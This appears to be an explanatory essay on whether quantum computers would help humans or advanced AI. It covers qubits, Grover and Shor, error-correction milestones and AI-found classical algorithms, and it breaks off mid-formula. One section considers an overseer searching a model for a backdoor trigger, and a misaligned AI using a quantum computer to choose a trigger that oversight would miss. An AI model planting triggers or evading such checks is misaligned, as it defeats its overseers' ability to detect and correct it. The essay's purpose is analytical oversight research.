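# Could quantum computing shift the balance between humans and advanced AI systems?

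## What the question asks and what a quantum computer does

A quantum computer computes with the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. It can solve some problems, though far from all, in many fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Researchers call ordinary computers, including phones and the chips that run today's AI systems, "classical". Today's quantum computers are small and prone to error. A mature one, able to correct errors throughout a long calculation, could break much of the encryption that protects the internet and calculate how molecules behave. AI systems are also growing stronger, which raises the question of whether quantum computers would help humans keep the upper hand over advanced AI, strengthen the AI instead, or change little.

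### Two sides and four contests

"Humans against AI" is a loose description because it covers several human actors: rival states, the companies that build and use AI, and overseers, meaning the people or systems that check what an AI system does. An AI system may be a tool of one of these actors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes dangers of this kind, including military uses by states and cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI makes easier. An AI system may also act against all of these actors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this as the greater danger, since an AI system that stops being a passive tool might permanently disempower humanity. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

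What counts as a shift depends on which of these cases applies. If an intelligence service has AI agents run a quantum computer to read a rival's mail, the balance shifts between the two states. It doesn't shift between humans and AI unless the agents are misaligned and can use the mail for their own ends.

A quantum computer could affect the balance between humans and advanced AI systems in four areas. It might make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It could also break codes, which would let whoever controls it read other people's secrets and forge their signatures. In chemistry and materials research, it could give an advantage to whoever uses it to design a useful or dangerous substance first. Finally, it could make oversight easier or harder, since an overseer might use one to check an AI system more thoroughly, but an AI system running on one might be harder to inspect.

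### Who has raised the question

Few people have addressed this question, and the five works discussed here span twenty-eight years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and estimated when computers would be powerful enough for it. He gave quantum computing only half a sentence, qualified with "maybe", in a note on long-term hardware, and later writers have relied on that remark more than it justifies. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, judged the technology mostly irrelevant to the safety research of the time, with possible exceptions in oversight. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, worried about what a misaligned AI could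 do with simulated chemistry, and remarked on how few scholars had looked at the subject. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, saw no clear path from quantum technology to superintelligence. By contrast, Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect the two technologies to merge and give AI abilities it could never have on classical chips.

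Some papers cover related topics. *Quantum AGI* (2025) and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) work out mathematically what a generally intelligent agent would look like if quantum physics governed its inner workings, and *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) applies ideas from AI safety to quantum machine-learning models. But they don't cover how quantum computing would affect the balance between humans and AI. Answering that question means piecing together research on quantum algorithms, cryptography and AI that was mostly done for other purposes.

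### Qubits, measurement and interference

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, the qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. Physicists write the qubit's state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are the amplitudes. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Nobody can observe the amplitudes directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|² (the two add up to 1), and replaces the original state with |0⟩ or |1⟩, depending on the result.

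Unlike the probabilities in a coin toss, amplitudes can be negative, or more generally complex numbers, so they can cancel. A common operation called the Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, because the two contributions to the outcome 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which sum to zero, while the two contributions to the outcome 0 are both +1/2, which sum to one. Tossing a coin a second time never makes the result less random. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and every quantum algorithm that beats a classical one depends on it.

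Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. If both qubits start at 0, applying a Hadamard gate to the first and then a controlled-NOT gate, which flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1, produces the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each qubit is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, but the two results always match. The qubits are entangled, which means that the state of the pair cannot be described by giving each qubit its own pair of amplitudes. In general, n qubits need 2ⁿ amplitudes, so a full description of 300 entangled qubits would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

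That figure impresses people more than it should. Spiropulu and Neven, who are very hopeful about quantum AI, point out that comparatively few bits can go into or come out of the machine. Large-scale entanglement doesn't guarantee a speedup either. In *PHYS771 Lecture 10*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites the Gottesman–Knill theorem, which shows that a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of the two gates just described, however many qubits the circuit has.

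### Why it does not try all answers at once

A quantum computer cannot find the best answer to a problem just by putting every possible answer into superposition and testing them all in parallel. Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021), regards this usual popular explanation as the mistake from which the others follow. With 20 qubits, one can prepare an equal superposition of about a million candidate answers and run a test on it. But a measurement then returns a single candidate at random, and the chance that it is the right one is one in a million, no better than guessing. The misconception persists even among people who have heard it corrected. In *Speaking Truth to Parallelism at Cornell*, Aaronson describes a listener who praised a talk and then asked whether quantum computers could solve hard problems by trying all solutions at once,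 although the speaker had just spent half an hour denying it.

A search for a prize in one of four boxes shows what the machine does instead. Each box starts with an amplitude of 1/2. A test that recognises the prize flips the sign of its box's amplitude, so the amplitudes become 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Measuring at this point would not help, because a box's probability is the square of its amplitude, which is still one quarter for every box. The next operation replaces each amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus the old value. The average is 1/4, so each empty box goes to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the prize's box goes to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. After one test, a measurement is now certain to give the prize's box, whereas someone opening boxes might need to open three.

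This is the smallest case of Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching through possibilities, and one round is no longer enough as the number of boxes grows. With a million boxes, each amplitude starts at 1/1,000, and one round of test and averaging raises the right one by only about 2/1,000. It takes close to 800 rounds before a measurement is likely to succeed, which is still far fewer than the half a million openings a classical search needs on average. More generally, according to *The Physical and Contextual Limits of Quantum Speedup* (2026), each query to a problem prepares one coherent state, and the algorithm works when interference makes the states that belong to different answers distinguishable. For most problems, nobody knows how to arrange interference that gives a much larger speedup than Grover's. The known exceptions, such as factoring large numbers, for which Peter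 Shor found a method in 1994, have a special mathematical structure that an algorithm can exploit.

### No copies, and many qubits to make one

According to the no-cloning theorem, no operation can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The controlled-NOT gate, for example, can copy a 0 or a 1 onto a second qubit that starts at 0, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. But if the first qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the gate produces the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 instead of two independent qubits each in the original superposition. One therefore cannot save a backup halfway through a quantum calculation, or examine a copy while the original carries on. Sevilla and Moreno based their main worry about oversight on this limit.

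It also makes errors hard to fix. Even a stray electric field or a little heat can disturb a qubit by acting as an accidental measurement, a process called decoherence. Classical engineers protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote, but no-cloning rules this out for qubits. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one qubit over many entangled ones and repeatedly measures how they compare with their neighbours. These comparisons locate errors without revealing the protected state, which would destroy it. The hardware qubits are called physical qubits, and the more robust qubit they jointly encode is called a logical qubit.

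Each logical qubit requires many physical qubits, and the number varies with the hardware. Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, start their projections from 264 physical qubits per logical qubit for IBM's superconducting machines and 32 for IonQ's trapped ions. Adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable only if their error rate is below a certain threshold, and makes it less reliable otherwise. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, report that several kinds of hardware have achieved error rates below this threshold. A machine that corrects errors fast enough to run long computations reliably is fault-tolerant. Schiffer reserves the name "quantum computer" for fault-tolerant machines with more than 1,000 logical qubits, which is a reasonable picture of what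 "mature" means in this debate.

### Four conditions for a shift in the balance

Claims that quantum computing will favour humans or AI systems tend to rest only on the existence of a fast algorithm, but they need further support.

1. **The quantum computer speeds up a task that matters.** The task has to be one on which a contest turns, and the best quantum method for it has to scale better than the best classical one.
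2. **The gain survives the machine's costs.** Babbush and colleagues keep two words apart here: a "speedup" concerns how an algorithm scales, while an "advantage" means that a computation at a realistic size really does take less time or other resources. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) warns that quantum hardware is slow enough to wipe out gains that exist on paper, and loading data and reading out results cost time as well.
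3. **The other side has no classical substitute.** If it can get the same result, or cancel it, with ordinary computers, little has changed. Classical methods also keep improving, and Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, call them "moving targets" for that reason.
4. **Access is unequal.** One side can use a quantum computer and the other cannot, or at least cannot get nearly as much out of it.

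If any one of these conditions fails, the balance normally stays where it was. Suppose an overseer suspects that an AI model contains a hidden trigger, a five-word phrase that makes it misbehave. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases. This case meets the first condition, because finding the trigger matters and Grover's algorithm would reduce the number of tests to roughly the square root, about 6 × 10¹¹.

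The second is where the trouble starts. On the assumptions of Mejia and colleagues, a classical processor performs about 6,000 operations in the time that a fast superconducting quantum computer performs one, and the price of the quantum computer would buy 100 million such processors working in parallel. The two approaches break even when N/10⁸ = 6,000 × √N, which gives N ≈ 3.6 × 10²³. A five-word trigger happens to sit almost exactly there, and for anything shorter the classical machines finish first. If testing a phrase took a single operation, both searches would last about a week. But one run of even a modest language model takes a billion operations or so, and that stretches the week to some twenty million years, on the generous assumption that the model fits inside the quantum computer at all. Trapped-ion machines, with a slowdown of about 300 million, do far worse. (A stronger speedup,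 such as the one for factoring, is much less sensitive to these costs.)

Even if the overseer had a quantum computer with none of these overheads, whoever planted the trigger could respond by lengthening it from five words to ten. The quantum search would then need as many tests as the classical search for five words did. Lengthening the phrase takes almost no effort and no quantum hardware, so the third condition fails as well.

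A misaligned AI with a quantum computer could run the overseer's search in advance and choose a trigger that the search would miss. It may be difficult to keep the AI from getting access to a quantum computer. Schiffer noted in 2022 that small ones were already available over the cloud, and *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that AI agents which plan and run experiments on quantum hardware reduce the expertise needed to operate it. Sevilla and Moreno's hopes for quantum oversight depend on the overseer having a quantum computer that the AI lacks, and they left open whether that assumption is reasonable.

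## Which tasks a quantum computer speeds up, and when the gain survives the cost

A quantum computer takes far longer per step than a classical one, so whether a speedup helps in practice depends largely on its size.

### Quadratic and exponential speedups

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup, replacing N tests with about √N. It works on any problem for which a computer can recognise a right answer, such as guessing passwords, drawing up timetables or searching for a hidden trigger in an AI model. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) credits Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani with showing that Grover's speedup is the best possible for an unordered list. Better quantum software can't improve on it unless the problem has some pattern to exploit.

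Shor's algorithm, which factors a number by finding a hidden repeating pattern, gives a much larger speedup. Its steps grow roughly with the cube of the number's length, so doubling the number of digits makes it take about eight times as long. Under the standard formula for the best known classical method, the number field sieve, doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring take about a billion times as long. Researchers usually call this speedup exponential, although the sieve's running time grows somewhat more slowly than a true exponential. Quantum simulation of molecules and materials belongs in the same group, because an exact classical description can double in size with each added particle, while a quantum computer needs only a few more qubits. Both comparisons are with the best known classical method, and a better one may exist.

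Linear systems, large sets of equations common in statistics and engineering, are harder to classify. One quantum algorithm handles N such equations in a number of steps that grows only with the number of digits in N, but only under strict conditions on how the data enter the machine and what the user wants out of it. Sevilla and Moreno list it among the exponential speedups, though they consider a quadratic gain more usual. They also knew of no case in which quantum computing had helped anyone turn a vague problem into a precise one, so they treat it as a way to speed up work on problems that people have already formulated. If they are right, a quantum computer would give an AI system or a human team some answers sooner but would not help them decide what to ask.

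### What a quantum computer can compute at all

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve efficiently using random choices, with a small chance of error. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers, and EXP is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in exponential time.

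BPP lies inside BQP because a quantum computer can carry out ordinary logic and generate random bits with Hadamard gates. BQP lies inside EXP because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer if it runs for long enough. The classical computer stores the 2ⁿ amplitudes of the n qubits, updates them after every gate, and squares the magnitudes of the final amplitudes to get the probability of each result. For 50 qubits, the amplitudes take up about 18 million gigabytes.

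A slower simulation needs very little memory. The final amplitude of each outcome is a sum of contributions, like the +1/2 and −1/2 that cancel when a qubit passes through two Hadamard gates. A classical computer can compute these contributions one at a time, keeping only the running total. With 100 Hadamard gates there may be 2¹⁰⁰ contributions, too many to add up within the age of the universe. The method still works in principle, which places BQP inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) cites this inclusion as established.

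Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP. A proof would also settle a decades-old open question by showing that some problems in PSPACE have no efficient classical solution. Most researchers believe that BQP is larger, partly because so many people have failed to find a fast classical way to factor numbers. They also believe that quantum computers can't efficiently solve NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check and include many kinds of scheduling and planning. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions by one of its models to 372 open problems in mathematics. Fortnow judged that none of them brought researchers closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

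The simulation argument also rules out hypercomputation by quantum computers, which would mean solving problems that no ordinary program can solve in any amount of time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gets this right in every case. If one did, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. If a quantum computer could decide the halting problem, a classical computer could also decide it by simulating the quantum computer, however slowly, which would contradict Turing's proof.

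Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits of information, as Alexander Holevo proved in 1973. Advocates of quantum hypercomputation have pointed out that an amplitude can have infinitely many digits, so that a single qubit seems to hold unlimited information, but the later digits hardly affect the result. Errors in successive gates at worst add up. If a million gates are each accurate to one part in a billion, the final probabilities are right to within about two parts in a thousand, so a classical simulation can round its numbers. The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that hypercomputation schemes generally depend on something infinite, such as unlimited memory or perfectly precise measurement. An AI system with a quantum computer, like its overseers, would therefore be unable to write a general test for what an arbitrary program will eventually do.

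### Why large speedups need structure

Factoring has a hidden pattern that suits a quantum computer. Whether planning, persuasion or research in general could gain a similar speedup depends partly on how much structure such a speedup requires. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, calls researchers' knowledge of this "radically incomplete" for total computing time. They understand it much better in the simpler query model, which counts only how often an algorithm queries its input and ignores the calculation between queries. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, pictures the input as a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query acts on a superposition of several.

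In this model, exponential savings on yes-or-no questions require a promise, meaning a guarantee that the input has a certain form. The core of Shor's algorithm, for example, relies on a promise that the input repeats at regular intervals. Very few inputs do, and among 1,000-bit strings, about one in 10²⁹⁸ repeats every ten bits.

Aaronson and Ambainis (2014), in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, showed that quantum computers offer no exponential savings on a broad family of problems, those that stay the same when the labels of the inputs and outputs are shuffled. One example is checking whether a long list contains a duplicate. If there are enough possible outputs, the number of quantum queries is at least about the seventh root of the classical number. They also conjectured a limit for yes-or-no questions about random data, which Turturean (2026) proved in November 2026 in *A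 Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model produced the mathematics, working inside a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence. They had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

For any quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question with T queries, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability of a yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, with at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries. Doubling T always multiplies this bound by 256, whereas an exponential bound would grow by a larger factor with each doubling. The theorem therefore rules out exponential savings on those inputs but leaves room for large polynomial ones. The bound is too loose for practical use, since with T = 10, an error of 0.1 and 1% of inputs excluded, it is about 7 × 10⁴² queries.

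The proof starts from the fact that a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits. Each query raises the degree of the amplitudes by at most one, and squaring the amplitudes doubles the degree, so T queries give a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical computer can then imitate the algorithm by reading the bit with the most influence on the polynomial, meaning the largest average squared change when that bit flips. It fixes that bit at the value it read and repeats until the polynomial's value hardly varies.

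This would fail if the polynomial varied a lot while no single bit had much influence on it. The average of a million random bits has no influential bit, but it also varies very little. It almost always lies within a few thousandths of one half, so the computer can guess it without reading any bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a bounded polynomial of low degree varies a lot, at least one bit must have substantial influence. Before 2026, the best general guarantee of that influence shrank exponentially as the degree grew, whereas Turturean's shrinks only with the sixth power of the degree.

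In an exposition of the proof for specialists, Blanc and colleagues trace the improvement to a new inequality. At each input, the bits can be assigned weights so that flipping any set of them changes the polynomial by at most their total weight. Earlier work had shown that for low-degree polynomials, these weights can be chosen with a small total. The new inequality implies that whenever the totals are small, some bit must be influential, whatever the degree. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), from the same month, derives the conjecture differently.

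Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that most specialists didn't expect to exist. He was replying to readers who thought it ruled out all quantum advantage. The theorem limits speedups on random data, and Shor's algorithm works on periodic data, which are very far from random. Simulations of physics and chemistry mostly don't use the query model. Even on random data, the limit covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022, Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem, where the task is to produce a solution, that a quantum computer can solve on such data with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. The theorem also doesn't settle whether BQP is larger than BPP.

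The burden of proof is on anyone who claims that quantum computers would make AI systems vastly better at thinking in general. An exponential gain requires a pattern that interference can pick out and classical methods miss, and the few known examples are mostly mathematical or physical. Real problems involving language, images and markets are full of patterns, but ordinary computers exploit patterns too, and today's AI systems are very good at it.

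### How large a search must be before Grover's algorithm pays

The quadratic speedup is still available for the many tasks without such a pattern, but its value depends on how fast the machines are. This example assumes that a classical cluster checks 10¹⁵ candidates a second, as a million chips could if each checked a billion. It also assumes that a quantum computer takes 1 millisecond for each step of Grover's algorithm, enough time for about a thousand consecutive logical operations at a microsecond each. The quantum computer needs about (π/4)√N steps to search N candidates.

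| Candidates | Classical cluster | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 second | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes | 9 days |
| 10²¹ | 12 days | 9 months |
| 6 × 10²³ | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 years | 250 years |

The two machines break even where N/10¹⁵ = (π/4)√N/1,000, which gives about 6 × 10²³ candidates and a search of nearly 20 years. The quantum computer is slower on any search the cluster can finish in less time than that. This comparison slightly favours the quantum computer, because it assumes the cluster checks every candidate, when on average it finds the answer halfway through its list. Allowing for that moves the break-even point to about 39 years.

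Faster quantum hardware would sharply shorten the break-even time, which is proportional to the square of the time per step. At 10 microseconds a step, it would be 17 hours. But extra machines help classical search more than quantum search. Doubling the number of chips halves the cluster's time, whereas dividing a search of N candidates among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, because each still has to take (π/4)√(N/100) steps. Matching the cluster's 17 minutes on 10¹⁸ candidates would take about 617,000 quantum computers.

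*Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (Babbush et al., 2021) reached a similar conclusion by estimating running times from detailed models of error correction. It found that quadratic speedups wouldn't give early fault-tolerant machines an advantage without a significant improvement in error correction, even if logical operations ran more than ten times faster. Mejia and colleagues' 2025 calculator, used earlier for the five-word trigger, puts the break-even size at about 3.6 × 10²³, close to the result here.

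Stronger speedups avoid this problem. The 2021 paper found that quartic speedups, which reduce N steps to about the fourth root of N, are much more practical. With the same assumed machines, a quartic speedup would break even at 10¹⁶ candidates, after ten seconds. An exponential speedup can make up for even more overhead. Suppose that a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ checks on the cluster and n³ steps of a millisecond each on the quantum computer. The quantum computer becomes faster at n = 58, where it takes a little over three minutes. At n = 100, it takes 17 minutes, while the cluster takes 40 million years.

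Kammerlander and colleagues' compendium collects speedups better than quadratic, and contests between humans and AI systems are more likely to depend on these than on Grover's algorithm. Grover's algorithm would matter only if one side had a search worth running for months or years and its opponent had few ordinary chips. Companies and states that run advanced AI have enormous numbers of chips.

### A moving classical baseline

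These calculations assume the classical method stays the same, but classical methods improve. In late 2026, AI systems improved several of them. One example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965, the standard way to compute it has been the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N operations for N samples and is used in MRI scanners and mobile phones. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

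An algorithm in OpenAI's October release reduced the number of operations to about N (log N)^0.9999999999999. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that it beat the FFT only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Others soon lowered the exponent by about 0.003 (*A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, 2026), which for a million samples would save roughly 1% if the constant factors were equal. On November 24 OpenAI published a much larger improvement, to about N√(log N), and a proof that no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that both results apply to linear circuits, a model that counts weighted sums of two numbers and ignores the work of moving data. For a million samples, the factor multiplying N falls from roughly 20 to roughly 4.5, so even flawless code would run at most four or five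 times faster. Maier expects scanners and software to keep using the FFT.

None of this affects Shor's algorithm, because the quantum Fourier transform inside it does a different job from the FFT. It acts on N amplitudes in only about (log N)² steps, but nobody can read out the transformed list. The episode matters more as a warning that the best known algorithm may not be the best possible. The FFT had been the fastest known method for six decades. Another October algorithm also got below n log n, for multiplying large whole numbers. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that experts widely believed nothing could beat that bound.

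Other results from the same weeks bear on Grover's algorithm. In the subset-sum problem, the task is to find out whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, so a plain Grover search takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a classical algorithm that takes about 2^(0.49n). In 3SAT, the task is to set n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Plain Grover again takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model found a classical method whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√(log n)), which is eventually smaller. Taken literally, that formula gives the classical method an advantage only above about 4,000 variables, where either method would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps. A quantum computer may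 be able to speed up the new methods too, so it could still have an advantage on these problems. But classical trial and error is no longer the right baseline for judging Grover.

A quantum computer gives one side an advantage only if the other has no classical substitute. An AI system that can discover better classical algorithms has less need of a quantum computer, and so do people who can use such a system. Small improvements to classical algorithms can cancel a quadratic quantum speedup, which is a narrow lead to begin with. An exponential speedup would survive them and disappear only if someone found a fundamentally faster classical algorithm. For the Fourier transform, OpenAI's proof shows how far the amount of classical computation can fall in the linear-circuit model. There is no comparable proof for factoring, where the case for a quantum advantage still depends on nobody having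 found a fast classical method.

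## How far the machines have come, and whether advanced AI arrives first

The larger speedups are useful only on a fault-tolerant computer, one that corrects its own errors throughout a long calculation, and as of December 2026 nobody has one. Some of the best machines have only about a hundred qubits. Researchers have used them to demonstrate most parts of a fault-tolerant computer, usually one at a time, and have started to run small algorithms that combine several parts.

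### One machine with 94 logical qubits, or 12, or one

Quantinuum's Helios computer, introduced in 2025, traps 98 barium ions and uses each one as a qubit. In different experiments, researchers have encoded 94, 48, 12, 8 or one logical qubit in it. The number depends on how much protection against errors they want, which they measure by the code's distance. A code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once, rounded down, so a distance-7 code can correct three errors and a distance-3 code can correct one. A distance-2 code can detect a single error but can't correct it.

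| Logical qubits | Ions in the code | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 96 | 2 | All 94 entangled, with about 95% fidelity |
| 48 | 80 | 4 | No logical errors seen, but 38% of runs lost per correction cycle |
| 12 | 84 | 3 | Better than guessing on a small optimisation problem |
| 8 | 30 | 3 | 55% fidelity in the hardest test |
| 1 | 37 | 7 | About 5 errors in a million correction rounds |

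(Fidelity measures how closely the final state matches the intended one.)

The two highest counts come from Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*. Their 94-qubit code uses only two ions for protection, so the team discards any run in which a check finds an error. The 48-qubit code can repair some errors, but it loses 38% of runs per cycle, and at that rate fewer than 1% would survive ten cycles. The approach helps with short computations. Among the runs they kept, logical gates failed about once in 9,000, compared with about once in 1,250 for gates on bare ions.

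*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes a logical qubit made from 73 ions, 37 to hold it and 36 to check for errors. The error rate per million rounds was 550 at code distance 3, 38 at distance 5, and about 5 at distance 7, where there were three failures in 580,000 rounds. This is a roughly twelvefold drop at each step. Theory predicts this pattern because the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p₀)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p₀ the threshold and d the distance, so raising d by two divides the logical rate by p₀/p. If the factor of twelve held, distance 13 would bring errors down to about 3 in a billion rounds, using 253 ions per logical qubit. A thousand such qubits would need about a quarter of a million ions.

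Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) from JPMorganChase and Quantinuum ran complete algorithms on logical qubits. Their largest trial chose investments for a toy portfolio using 12 logical qubits, which took up 97 of the machine's 98 ions, and 2,132 two-qubit gates on those ions. It beat random guessing but did worse than a shorter version with 1,132 gates, because the errors from the extra gates outweighed the benefit of the algorithm's extra step. On a related problem, circuits with up to eight logical qubits performed about as well as the same circuits with no encoding, so at that size the benefit of error correction roughly offset the errors it added.

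Perlin and colleagues acknowledge that they made each component of their circuits fault-tolerant but not the computation as a whole, and they call the portfolio problem "highly simplified". They also ran a tiny version of the quantum algorithm for linear systems. Adding up the errors of its main parts suggested that 1% to 4% of runs would go wrong, but over 30% failed a built-in check. Good figures for separate components are therefore a poor guide to how a whole algorithm will perform.

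### The missing gate and the race to decode

Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates alone give no quantum speedup, so a useful machine needs another kind of gate. The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of 1 by e^(iπ/4). In the most common codes, a machine can't apply this gate directly to a logical qubit. Instead, it prepares a separate qubit in a "magic state" and uses up that qubit to perform the gate. Lavasani and colleagues say reliable magic states are the main component still missing from their scheme.

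In October 2026, Google announced that magic state cultivation works on Willow, its 105-qubit superconducting chip (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026, *Bringing the magic*). The technique repeatedly checks a small encoded magic state, then enlarges the code around it. The experiment used 54 of the qubits and reduced errors about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000 (Rojas, 2026, *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*).

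Each T gate of this kind ends in a measurement, and the machine needs the corrected result before it can continue. A classical program called a decoder uses the error checks to work out what went wrong. *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) states the basic requirement that the decoder process data at least as fast as the machine produces it. If the decoder takes twice as long, twice as much new data piles up while the machine waits for one result, and the next wait is twice as long. After twenty T gates in a row, the wait is about a million times the first one.

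On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum reported a small computation in which a decoder kept up with the quantum computer. The decoder ran on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip also used to train AI models. At seven points its answer determined the next operation, giving 128 possible paths. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that the decoder typically took 1.17 milliseconds and at most 34.17 milliseconds, while the machine took 40 milliseconds to run a single layer of operations. In a separate benchmark, decoding reduced the error per layer from 10.79% to 0.719%. In the hardest test, the researchers did the final decoding afterwards, kept 75% of the runs and reached 54.9% fidelity. Quantinuum said it believes this is the industry's first universal fault-tolerant computation with such decoding, according to the press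 release reproduced in Rehman's *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (2026). The company also warned that the results may not carry over to larger machines.

### Accuracy against speed

Helios takes 40 milliseconds per layer, so a calculation a million layers deep would take 11 hours, and one a billion layers deep would take 15 months. In the earlier example of Grover's algorithm, a thousand consecutive operations took one millisecond. Helios would need 40 seconds, which would raise the break-even time from 20 years to about 30 billion years.

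Superconducting chips are much faster but make more errors. Willow completes a round of error checks in about 1.1 microseconds. In Google's 2024 experiment at distance 7, it made a logical error about once in 700 rounds, compared with once in 200,000 on Helios. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) describes another superconducting processor, which performed operations between two distance-3 logical qubits. Errors occurred in about 3% of rounds, more than fifty times the rate on Helios at the same distance.

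Decoding is also harder at this speed. NVIDIA measured 3.84 microseconds for a signal to travel from a quantum controller to a GPU and back, which is negligible for Helios but longer than three rounds on Willow. A fixed delay is tolerable at that size as long as the decoder doesn't fall further behind. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that a decoder on a single programmable chip has processed over a million rounds a second at distance 19, about the pace superconducting machines require.

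Neutral-atom machines, which use lasers to hold and move individual atoms, can have more qubits. In 2025, Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues at Harvard demonstrated error correction with up to 448 atoms, and errors roughly halved when they increased the code's distance. IBM has focused on finding calculations where its present machines beat classical ones. It says researchers achieved this in 2026, and it next aims to show an effect on industry by 2028, according to *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026). Vellante thinks the first claim is generally accepted, but expects practical benefits to industry to be years away.

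News headlines rarely include the figures needed to compare such results. For example, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) leads with 70 logical qubits and a task that would take supercomputers years. The first figure to look for is the error rate per logical operation, since a calculation with a billion operations needs a rate of around one in a billion. Readers also need to know how many runs the researchers discarded, whether the circuit included T gates, whether decoding kept pace and how long each layer took. The number of physical qubits only sets a ceiling on what is possible. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) proposes measuring computing power directly, with timed tests on both bare and encoded qubits.

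### Forecasts and roadmaps

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, made a forecast precise enough to check. They took the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines since 2007 and assumed that both would keep improving exponentially. They combined the two into an index of "generalized logical qubits", which estimates how many nearly perfect qubits a machine could support:

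N × [4 log(√10 p/10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01/p) + 1]⁻²
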